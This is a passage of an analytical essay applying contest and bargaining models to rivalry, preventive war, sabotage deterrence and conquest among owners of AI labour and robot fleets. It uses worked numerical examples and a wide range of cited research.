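Being good at production can make an owner weaker. Suppose two owners have 100 units of resources each and m is 1. The first owner's robots turn a unit into four crates of goods, and the second owner's robots turn it into one. With secure property, the first owner would have 400 crates and the second 100. Without secure property, the first owner puts about 42 units into arms and the second about 83. Together they produce only about 250 crates, and the second owner, with twice the arms, can expect two-thirds of them, or about 167, which is more than it would have had under secure property. The first owner can expect the remaining 83, a loss of almost four-fifths of its income.

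This happens because the better producer gives up four crates to make a unit of arms, while the worse producer gives up only one. Hirshleifer described a related pattern, the paradox of power, in which poorer contenders tend to gain on richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. Skaperdas sees the pattern in the peoples of the Central Asian steppe, who produced little but were good at war and repeatedly conquered settled empires. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that kings and knights lived well for centuries by coercing others rather than by producing anything. Skaperdas also reports a finding by Gonzalez that a country could rationally refuse a better production technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage.

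Skaperdas also warns against taking the result literally, since it does not hold for every way of producing goods. For AI labour, much depends on whether the same machines can both produce and fight. An owner whose AI agents write excellent software but cannot fly a drone would be like the settled empire. If the same robots can both farm and fight, having robots that are better at both is equivalent to having more of them, so the comparison is between an owner with many resources and an owner with few.

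In the model, two equally productive owners acquire the same quantity of arms and can expect the same share of the goods, even if one has twice the resources of the other. If one owner has 140 units, the other has 60, and m is 1, each puts 50 into arms and can expect half of the 100 crates they produce with the remaining units. Compared with what they would have if property were secure, the poorer owner loses 10 crates and the richer one loses 90.

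This equality ends when the poorer side has put everything into arms and still cannot keep up. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, that happens once its resources fall below m/(2 + m) of the richer side's, which is a third when m is 1. From there, the richer side's chance of winning rises slowly as its lead grows. With 15 times the resources, it puts a fifth of them into arms and wins 75% of the time. With 99 times the resources, it puts in about 9% and wins 90% of the time. A very large lead therefore overrides the paradox and lets the richer side dominate while putting only a small share of its resources into arms.

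When decisiveness is low, the poorer side can keep up despite a much larger gap in resources. If m is 1/4, it can do so until it has less than a ninth of the richer side's resources. In the example of the two valleys, where one fleet of robots doubled every six months and the other every year, the faster-growing valley would pass the threefold mark after about 19 months and the ninefold mark after about 38. Low decisiveness would therefore delay the change in power by about a year and a half, but not prevent it.

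Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, concludes that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness (m) is high enough. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) models contests in which both sides stake all they have and the winner ends up with everything. Suppose one side has 100 and the other has 50. If m is 2, the richer side wins 80% of the time and can expect to end up with 120 on average. If m is 1/2, it wins 59% of the time and can expect only 88. If m is 1, it can expect the 100 it started with. The threshold in these contests is therefore m = 1, above which wars tend to concentrate wealth.

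Both results about the weaker side also assume that the owners don't mind risk and that their products can replace one another. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if either assumption fails, the side with more resources is more likely to win. Rulers who might lose their lives mind risk, so the paradox is probably weaker in reality than in these examples.

### Whether anarchy could last

These models assume anarchy, meaning that people can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Anarchy in this sense need not be chaotic. The book version of Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* opens with a list of examples that includes international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between male elephant seals. The original paper (1995) gives two conditions for anarchy to last. Decisiveness must be low enough that extra fighting effort brings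 strongly diminishing returns, and incomes must stay above the minimum needed to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may turn into a hierarchy or into a formless state that Hirshleifer called "amorphy".

Cheap AI labour would help owners meet the income condition. If it raised output tenfold and m were 1, half of the output would still go to arms, but the other half would be five times what the owners used to produce in total. People without machines, savings, land or public support would earn too little to survive as independent parties, let alone pay for arms. Anarchy could therefore last among the owners while everyone else lived under an owner's control.

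An owner's income could also collapse quickly in a war, because a robot economy depends on power stations and chip factories, and robots produce nothing without electricity.

The effect on decisiveness is much harder to predict. Decisiveness might rise because robots would remove some of what has saved losing sides in the past. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, mentions sanctuaries and refuges, imperfect information, and victors who become tired or distracted. Cheap surveillance would leave fewer places to hide, and machines could continue a pursuit around the clock without tiring or getting distracted.

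Battle records give some support to this. Jia and Skaperdas summarise a 2002 study in which Rotte and Schmidt analysed battles since 1600. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better military intelligence by 26. Going from two attackers per defender to three added only about 5 points, and superior technology had no clear effect. If both sides ran equally good AI systems, differences between commanders and between soldiers might disappear, and the size of each force would then decide more battles. If only one side had such systems, it would gain the advantage that good leadership used to give.

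A gain of 5 points would crudely convert to an m of roughly 1/2 in the formula. The military historians who rated leadership and morale already knew who had won, and most of the engagements lasted no more than a day. Decisiveness could be higher for whole wars than for single battles, because luck averages out. A side with a 60% chance of winning each battle has about an 83% chance of winning most of 21 battles, if the outcomes are independent.

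Cheap drones could hurt rich countries that are slow to change their arsenals without lowering decisiveness, which is how much a larger force improves a side's odds of winning. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), AI lets relatively cheap systems find and destroy far more expensive ones, and modern war increasingly depends on attrition. When a weapon that costs thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one that costs millions, a rich country's existing arsenal is worth less than it seems. Drones are therefore the usual argument that AI will help the weak. But this is mainly a fact about the price of arms, and if both sides can buy drones, the rich side can buy more of them. The odds then depend on how much it helps to have twice as many drones as the enemy, and in a war of attrition it may help a lot.

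Nobody seems to have estimated m for cyber operations, but a simple case suggests it could be 1 or lower. Suppose two owners use AI agents to look for the same flaw in the software that controls a robot fleet, and whoever finds it first takes over the fleet. If every agent is equally likely to find the flaw first, an owner with ten times as many agents has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, which is what the formula gives when m is 1. If copies of the same agent tend to look in the same places, extra copies add less and m is lower, though more varied agents would bring it back towards 1.

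In the guns-and-butter model, higher decisiveness always makes things worse because it leads to more arms and fewer goods. The advantage of attack over defence, a related quantity, may have a less simple effect. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds that states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This is somewhat reassuring about the damage that wars do, but a quick conquest with few losses is close to the worst case for concentrated power.

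### What the models leave out

The usual formula makes disarmament impossible by construction. If neither side has any arms, a single gun raises its owner's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so somebody always buys the gun. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw, since peace and surrender do happen, and proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio:

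p1 = 1/(1 + e^(k(G2 − G1))).

The parameter k has a similar role to m. When nobody is armed, the first gun raises its owner's chance of winning by only about k/4, so disarmament can last if the gain, Vk/4, is no larger than the price of the gun. In Hirshleifer's example, V is 100, k is 0.04 and a gun costs 1, so the gain equals the price and neither side arms. If guns become ten times cheaper for both sides, the first gun still brings a gain of 1 but costs only 0.1, and both sides have a reason to arm.

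A price cut that everyone shares may not change who wins, as exclusive access could, but it can still end a disarmed peace. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, which analyses the difference formula in full, finds that conflicts modelled this way can result in peace, submission, insurgency or war. It also finds that advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict and less often help to resolve it.

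Under the difference formula, an unarmed side can also keep part of the prize. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side arms and the second gives up without arming, but the second still keeps about 7% of the prize. Hirshleifer explains that finding and carrying off everything of value is expensive even when nobody resists. Robots that could search, catalogue and guard cheaply would reduce that expense, and the harsher ratio formula might then describe the world better than it does today.

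It is unclear which formula fits real wars. Jia and Skaperdas say the ratio form is popular because it is mathematically convenient, and they found very few attempts to test either form on battles. In one such test, Hwang concluded that the ratio form fits the wars of seventeenth-century Europe. Much of the data for the Second World War records only the ratio of the two sides' strength, so researchers cannot use it to test a formula based on the difference.

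The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. This describes human armies poorly, because soldiers can desert or mutiny, but it would fit an obedient robot fleet much better. It would still leave out disputes over who commands the fleet. A company's directors may disagree about an attack, and a general may use the robots against the government that paid for them.

The guns-and-butter model's largest omissions are law and norms. Rich countries at peace spend a few percent of their income on arms, far less than the fifth that the model predicts even when m is only 1/4. Part of the reason is surely that courts, treaties and habit protect most property most of the time, and that much of what a modern country produces is hard to carry off.

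Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a rule for settling disputes can reduce arming even if no authority enforces it. Suppose that war would destroy half of all goods, that m is 1, and that both sides expect to settle by sharing equally whatever they save by not fighting. Each side then puts a third of its resources into arms instead of half, because arms now affect only part of the division. They also suggest that norms against threats could reduce arming further. But they expect both sides to keep some arms as a last resort, because a settlement under anarchy holds only while each side could still fight.

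## Why rivals might fight when a bargain would cost both less

The models of arming explain why owners would build weapons, but not why they would use them. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. This is the strongest general argument for expecting peace among owners of AI labour, because it doesn't depend on goodwill, law or trade.

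Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the argument with $100. Two people can keep the money if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

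p − cA and p + cB.

The bargaining range lies between these limits, and its width is the total cost of war, cA + cB. If robots reduce this cost for their owners, there will be fewer bargains that both sides prefer to war, but there will always be some as long as war costs anything.

The robot owner at the border attacked because an attack was worth $55 million, while buying the land for $60 million would have brought a gain of only $40 million. The neighbour could have prevented the attack by cutting the price to $44 million, and would have been much better off than facing a four-in-five chance of losing the land for nothing. But such a sale would still be appropriation. If the argument is right, rivals will avoid fighting, but the strong could still take most of what the weak have.

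### What can stop a bargain

Fearon finds three ways in which rational leaders could still end up at war: private information, goods that nobody can divide, and commitment problems.

Leaders know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, so both sides may be sure of winning. In the $100 example, each would then expect $80 from a fight, and no split can give both that much. Talking doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a weak side also has reason to claim it is strong. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

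Owners of AI labour might often be in Japan's position. Satellite images can show how many data centres there are, but not how good the software inside them is. An owner who proved that a rival's robots had a security flaw could exploit the flaw only until the rival fixed it.

But Fearon doubts that ignorance of relative strength is often decisive. If it were, leaders should become less confident of winning when their opponents stand firm in a crisis, and Fearon knows of no clear case in which this happened. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that ignorance is a poor explanation for long wars, because each side knows the other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting.

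Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. Fearon thinks this rarely causes wars by itself, because rivals can pay each other compensation or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell argues that a lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of the prize without the destruction, so the obstacle is that the loser might refuse to hand it over. Even if only one side can control the world's best AI system, it could share the income with its rivals, but they would have to trust it to keep paying.

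That is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep its word once it is stronger. A large advantage from striking first can create one. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split gives both that much. At 65%, an attack is worth $45, so both sides do better with a split near the middle. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's whole fleet could give an advantage as large as the first. But Fearon notes that the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and concludes that such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse.

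Powell also shows that a faction may take its country to war because victory would help it stay in power, even though a settlement would leave the country as a whole with more.

### When one side is about to fall behind

The commitment problem that matters most for AI arises when one side is growing faster than the other. Suppose two sides share a pie worth 100 in each period, and the whole future after the current period is worth ten more periods, or 1,000. War destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner takes the rest for good. The slower side would win half the time today, so fighting now is worth

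0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440.

If the slower side waits, its chance of winning falls to 10%. The most the faster side can offer it today is the whole current pie, worth 100. Suppose that afterwards the slower side receives only what its threat of war is worth, 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80. Peace is then worth 180 to it in total, so it attacks. If its later chance of winning were 45%, peace would be worth 460, and it would not attack.

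The assumption about what the slower side receives later comes from Fearon's model, in which the stronger side makes demands that leave the weaker one just willing to accept them. Powell's version is more generous. It lets the slower side keep everything except what the faster side could get by fighting:

| Slower side's later chance of winning | Fighting now is worth | Peace, if it later gets only the value of its threat | Peace, if it later keeps all that avoiding war saves |
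|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 440 | 460 | 660 |
| 30% | 440 | 340 | 540 |
| 10% | 440 | 180 | 380 |

If the winner of the race would bargain hard, the slower side attacks when its chance of winning a war later would be below 42.5%, but if the winner would be generous, it attacks only when that chance would be below 17.5%. A moderate shift in power therefore causes war only if the winner would bargain hard, while a fall to 10% causes war in either case.

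Nobody in this example is ignorant or unusually greedy. The faster side could offer a much better deal than war by giving up the current pie and 340 of the later 1,000. The slower side would get 440, the same as from war now, and the faster side would get 660 instead of 440. But once the faster side is strong, it could get 720 by fighting, so the slower side can't rely on its promise to accept 660. Powell's general condition is that war breaks out when the amount one side can get by force rises by more than peace saves. Here, it rises by 280 (from 440 to 720), and peace saves 220.

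The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the slower side's chance of winning fell from 50% to 10% in eight steps of five percentage points, peace would hold at every step, even on the harsher assumption, because the faster side could compensate the slower side each time out of the current pie.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing power, and Russia could not have committed itself to staying out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon thinks the fear of decline only made war more likely and did not cause it alone.

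A concession can also shift power by itself. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell calculates that a concession is sure to lead to war only if it makes the odds of winning jump sharply, by 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of everything. Few islands or mountain passes could shift the odds that much, but a factory that made most of one side's AI chips might.

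### When a long view favours war

People often expect rivals who care about the future to cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find the opposite in a model where the loser of a war never recovers. Two equal sides meet in two periods. If they settle, they both have to pay for arms in both periods. If they fight in the first, the winner takes whatever survives and needs no arms in the second. Let φ be the share that survives a war, λ the weight both sides give to the second period, and m decisiveness, as before. They fight when

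φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2).

Sides that don't care about the future (λ = 0) never fight. If they care about both periods equally and m is 1, they fight whenever war would destroy less than a fifth of the prize. If m is 1/4, that threshold falls to about 6%. Sides that fight are risking war to get rid of each other, though neither is in decline.

Powell makes a similar point with a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that paying for a deterrent indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. The letter shows that leaders do think this way, but the United States kept paying and did not attack.

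McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the idea on 72 students in Los Angeles. A computer put them in pairs to compete for 100 points a round, and each student paid 30 points for arms. If both chose to split, each made 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random and the fight destroyed 30 points, so the winner made 40 and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner collected all 100 points without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing. The students chose once per pairing, knowing how likely each further round was:

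| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future clearly produced more fighting, although the step from 50% to 75% made no significant difference. But fighting paid better on average in the last two rows, so the experiment mostly shows that people follow such incentives, and it can't show that real rivals face them. A student who lost a fight also lost less than a dollar, while a ruler who loses a war may lose everything.

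The result also depends on how much war destroys. McBride and Skaperdas fixed the damage at 30 points, but *The Costs of Conflict* argues that cooperation is more likely if, more realistically, the damage grows with the quantity of arms. Two owners with enormous robot armies would then have more reason to settle than two with small ones.

Salib and Goldstein's argument that future trade favours peace rests on different assumptions about defeat from the argument above, so the two don't contradict each other. A long view favours peace if the loser can recover and retaliate, or if the winner needs a living trading partner, but it favours war if one victory ends the contest for good. Obedient machines could make such a final victory more likely, because captured robots don't organise a resistance.

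### What AI does to the bargain

Faster growth makes the problem worse because more power shifts in each period. In the two-valley example, if every robot can fight and m is 1, the slower-growing valley's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33% in the first year. If the periods in the worked example were years, that would be more than twice the drop the valley could accept on the harsher assumption.

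Growth can also make today's concessions small relative to the future. If the future were worth fifty periods instead of ten, fighting now would be worth 2,040, and handing over the current pie would make up for a drop of only 1.5 points. But the high interest rates that Trammell and Patel expect would have the opposite effect. It is unclear which effect would be larger, since that depends on whether the pie's growth rate exceeds the interest rate.

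AI might also help by reducing bluffing, because inspectors like the ones Shulman imagined could examine a rival's software. Inspection would not solve the commitment problem, which arises in the worked example even though both sides already know everything. If an inspector confirmed that a rival would be far stronger next year, the other side would have a reason to attack this year.

Inspection would therefore have to come with limits on growth or a way of sharing it. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their neighbours take compensating territory. This may be easier with AI than with land, since an owner can give a rival a copy of its software and keep its own. In the worked example, if sharing kept the slower side's chance of winning a later war at 45%, the faster side could expect about 640 from peace,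 compared with 440 from a war now.

A more ambitious idea is to put some of the machines under an AI system that both sides had tested and that would carry out the treaty whatever either side later ordered. This would be a real commitment if neither side could retrain the system or build a second fleet in secret, but nobody knows how to guarantee either condition.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who can't trust a leader's promises might try to stop the lead from growing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance through AI, using methods that range from covert interference with the training of its models to missile strikes on its data centres. They would have a motive to do so because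 they would face a dominant state if the bid succeeded and an AI system out of control if it failed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. They also cite two preventive attacks that were contemplated but never carried out. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear rival, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

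The worked example shows why the threat could be credible. Sabotage that kept the slower side's later chance at 45% instead of 10% would raise the value of peace to that side from 180 to 460. The slower side would therefore do better than by doing nothing, as long as it lost less than 280 by carrying out the sabotage. The victim might tolerate this, because peace worth 640 minus the cost of repairs could still be better than a war worth 440. The slower side would then carry out a small preventive attack instead of starting a large preventive war.

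*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a regime of this kind may be the default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and had enough capacity to sabotage it. If only one side could do this, it could hold back its rival while racing ahead itself.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches human abilities. It argues that deterrence would slow both sides down, while a race would speed them up. But the paper also says deterrence could fail if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Only the threat of missiles would then be left, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Projects have a strong reason to harden themselves, since the same security keeps out thieves.

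*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. But restraint and assurance are promises, so they would need some solution to the commitment problem.

Sabotage works best against a few recognisable projects, but an economy that ran on cheap AI labour would have chips in every industry. A rival that wanted to stop a country's military strength from growing would have to attack its ordinary economy, and it would be hard to say in advance how much growth counted as a bid for dominance.

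### Would leaders really attack first?

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied this most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. They conclude, according to the summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

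In the worked example, both sides know the later odds exactly, but real leaders would be acting on a forecast. If they believed that a rival's AI would cut their chance of winning to 10%, they would have a reason to attack even if the true figure was 45%. The newsletter Import AI notes that people who advise governments might make an attack more likely by explaining how powerful AI could become. Not telling leaders is also risky, because they could discover the shift late and have to respond in a hurry.

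In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors including Fearon also debate whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. All of this work relies on theory and on analogies with earlier technologies, because no state has yet had to choose between fighting and bargaining over AGI.

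*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding shared risks, such as misuse or AI systems that escape control, could create conditions for cooperation. In the worked example, a leader has less to gain from its lead if that lead might also harm it. Shared risks would discourage an attack less if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, because loss of control, one of the main shared risks, would disappear.

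In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself hard to defeat no matter who leads the AGI race, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This would require a more resilient AI industry and defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces. If such measures kept the slower side's chance of winning later near 45%, that side would have no reason to attack, and it wouldn't need to trust the leader or wreck the leader's data centres. But the defences would have to be ready before the leader pulled away, and a rival might see them as preparations for an attack.

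## Whether taking territory by force would pay

A threat of war improves a bargain only if the war itself would be worth fighting. In the example at the border, the owner's expenses ended when the attack succeeded, but a real conqueror also has to hold what it takes. Let H be the cost of holding the land, which the owner pays only after winning. Taking then beats trading when

p(V − H) − C − L > T.

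The attack in the example was worth $55 million, and buying the land brought a gain of $40 million. If holding the land costs $20 million, the attack is worth only $39 million, so the owner buys the land instead.

Cheap AI labour would probably raise V and lower H. Its effect on C, the cost of winning, depends on whether the defender also has cheap AI labour. L depends on what other countries are able and willing to do.

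### Why conquerors wanted people as well as land

When labour becomes abundant, production depends more on what labour can't replace, mainly land, energy and minerals. Suppose that N robots on a hectare produce √N units of goods a year and that each robot costs r units a year. The owner adds robots until one more would produce only as much as it costs, at N = 1/(4r²). The owner's profit, 1/(4r), is the rent of the land. If robots become ten times cheaper, the rent rises tenfold, and because each robot costs a tenth as much, the rent pays for a hundred times as many of them. Both an invader and a defender could therefore afford far more machines per hectare than before.

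Rents rise this much only if people keep wanting more goods and nobody finds a substitute for the land. Robots might find many substitutes, for example by mining poorer ores or covering deserts with solar panels. At about 100 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, panels on about 3% of the Sahara would produce roughly as much electricity as the world uses today. This might reduce the motive to fight over energy, but only briefly if growth were fast. If electricity demand doubled every year along with the economy, meeting it would take almost the whole desert in five years.

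*Productive Pacifists* finds that states that depend on land rents have more economic reason to conquer territory, whether they are democracies or autocracies. It suggests that large conquests became rarer partly because fewer states depend on them. Full automation could reverse this trend if rents again made up a large share of income in rich countries.

For most of history, though, land was worth little without people to work it. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, uses Russia to explain why rulers stopped people from leaving the land. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow was almost constantly at war and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land. Peasants then left the central regions for better soil along the Volga, which Moscow began to conquer in 1552. The conquests made labour even scarcer, and landowners competed for the peasants who stayed. The state gradually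 took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

Suppose a family on free land grows 100 sacks of grain and needs 40 to live. It won't work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks, so hiring it earns him nothing. If the law forbids the family to leave, the landowner can take up to 60. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. As late as the early nineteenth century, a Russian landowner's social standing depended more on the number of "souls" (registered male peasants) on the estate than on its size.

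Domar also explains when owning people stops paying. As a population grows and land runs short, wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker who will accept 40 sacks costs no more than a serf and is less trouble, so landowners free their serfs and live off rent from their land.

Cheap AI labour would push wages below that point. If a robot can grow the same 100 sacks for the equivalent of 5, the family's work is worth at most 5 sacks to a landowner, and the family still needs 40. Nobody would gain by enslaving these people or by keeping them on the land. A conqueror might leave them alone, pay them a pension, drive them out or kill them. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants, in peacetime and under a settled government, because sheep farming was more profitable and needed fewer workers.

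Feeding the inhabitants would be cheap, because robots could grow 40 sacks with only 2 sacks' worth of labour. The land used for their homes and food would cost more, so the pressure to remove them would be greatest where they lived on top of something valuable.

Economics alone would not decide their fate. Domar admits that the theory fails for England after the Black Death, when labour became very scarce but serfdom did not return, and he can explain this only by politics. Armed groups also kill many civilians without robots. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 76,500 deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians ("one-sided violence") in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024 and the most since 1994 (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*).

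### The dispute over occupied industrial economies

People have long disagreed about whether a conquered modern economy can be run at a profit. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) examines Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. The book leaves out the cost of the fighting and the reaction of other states, so in effect it tests only whether V is larger than H. It concludes that conquest can pay if the conqueror is ruthless.

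Many scholars had expected strikes, sabotage and uprisings to use up the profits of conquest. Liberman found that repression could prevent most of this resistance. Modern workers don't grow their own food, so an occupier can starve those who refuse to work. Cameras and computer records also help the police at least as much as they help the resistance.

An occupier could extract enormous sums. France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 were among the largest international transfers on record. According to Occhino, Oosterlinck and White's *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, the payments required a 16% cut in French consumption for twenty years.

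Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects to Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman could study only countries that had already lost, and whatever made France easy to defeat in 1940 probably also made it easy to exploit. Nobody knows how much Germany could have extracted from Britain, which it never conquered. The one case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, also fits Liberman's argument badly. By one estimate, the empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two-thirds of it for Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the Eastern European allies came to $17 billion a year.

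Brooks then argues that advanced economies have become harder to loot even if nobody resists. The most skilled people can flee, and machines lose much of their value without the workers who know how to run them. New products need investors willing to take risks, and few will invest under an invader who can confiscate the proceeds. The invader's close supervision also tends to stifle new ideas. Companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader captures only some stages. Brooks considers none of these arguments decisive by itself and applies the conclusion only to the most advanced economies.

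Cheap AI labour would weaken most of the arguments that conquest does not pay. A conqueror whose own AI systems could run a captured factory would not need the engineers who had fled. It could do its research at home, where an occupation would not frighten investors, and obedient AI researchers could keep working under supervision. The argument about dispersed production holds up better, because anyone who seized a chip factory today would still depend on machines, chemicals and designs from several other countries. That protection would last until robots could carry out every stage of production in one place.

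Defenders could also delete their AI models, send copies abroad, or build chips that stop working without a regular signal from outside. A thief could copy the models without invading. That would leave an army mostly physical things to capture, such as mines, power stations, land and any chips the defenders had failed to disable.

Cheap AI labour would also change Liberman's argument. Threatening to starve people unless they work would be useless if nobody wanted their work, but the occupier would no longer need their cooperation, so running the conquered country would be more like running an oil field than running occupied Belgium.

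### What it would take to hold a country

Even oil fields have been fairly safe from great powers recently. *Crude Calculations* (2021) offers an explanation, based on the conqueror's own productivity, for why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract. Higher productivity has opposing effects on the profits of conquest. One is to raise the opportunity cost, which is what the conqueror gives up by using its resources for conquest. If 800,000 workers could each produce $80,000 a year at home, sending them abroad as soldiers costs $64 billion a year in lost output. For a country where each produces $8,000, the loss is $6.4 billion.

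Robots would remove much of this restraint, first in the richest countries. An owner who can build more robots can add a guard without taking a robot off the farm, so an extra guard costs only as much as another robot.

Military planners often say that pacifying a hostile country takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, which is 800,000 for a country of 40 million. The figure is a rough average from past operations. Germany needed fewer of its own people in France because French police did much of the work, and forces above this ratio have failed elsewhere.

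Suppose a human soldier costs $100,000 a year, and an army that rotates its troops needs two soldiers at home for every one abroad. Suppose also that a robot costs $30,000 to buy and $10,000 a year to maintain, does everything a human guard does, and works around the clock. If one robot works as many hours as five people, 160,000 robots would be enough to replace 800,000 human guards.

| Occupying force | Cost per year |
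|---|---|
| 800,000 soldiers, no rotation | $80 billion |
| 2.4 million soldiers, a third of them abroad at any time | $240 billion |
| 160,000 robots that each last three years | $3.2 billion |
| 160,000 robots, each destroyed and replaced once a year | $6.4 billion |
| 160,000 robots, each destroyed and replaced once a month | $59 billion |

If the country yields the conqueror $80 billion a year, a human occupation breaks even at best, while an occupation using robots that last a year or more makes a profit of over $70 billion. The cost estimates for a human occupation may well be too low. *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2022) cites an estimate that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq cost the United States between $4 trillion and $6 trillion.

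A resistance could still make the occupation expensive. In the last row of the table, it destroys the whole robot fleet once a month, or 1.9 million robots a year. If destroying each robot takes ten small drones at $500 apiece, the resistance would spend a little under $10 billion a year to inflict almost $58 billion of damage, and a sympathetic neighbour might pay for the drones. But the conqueror would still make about $21 billion a year, and cheaper robots or better protection against drones would raise that figure quickly.

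A conqueror could also avoid most of these costs by taking only what it wanted. If 2,000 people live around a lithium deposit, it would need 40 guards at the same ratio. A conqueror that wants minerals or sunlight has no reason to occupy the capital unless the government keeps fighting back. Cheap AI labour might therefore make small, selective seizures profitable long before it made conquering whole countries profitable.

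However, no robot on the market can do a guard's job. The war in Ukraine gives the best indication of how far the technology has come. Small drones have taken over much of the work of artillery and scouts. Ground robots carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, and in July 2025 another Ukrainian unit reported taking prisoners without sending in infantry. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026) counts autonomous weapons, drone swarms and AI-assisted targeting among the methods that armies now use routinely.

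But people drive most of the ground robots remotely, so the robots do more to move soldiers out of danger than to replace them. Infantry still hold the trenches and search the buildings. North Korea, which SIPRI lists beside Russia as a party to the war, made its most visible contribution by sending thousands of soldiers. Russia governs the occupied regions with human police and officials. Drones have not brought quick conquest either, because they make any movement near the front dangerous for both sides.

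Policing a hostile town is probably harder than attacking a trench. A guard has to tell a shopkeeper from a courier, often in a crowd, and even the best general-purpose model failed most of Yang and colleagues' simulated jobs. AI is already much better at surveillance tasks such as listening to phone calls, translating them and recognising faces. An early AI-assisted occupation would therefore probably use machines for surveillance and soldiers for patrols, and would need fewer soldiers overall.

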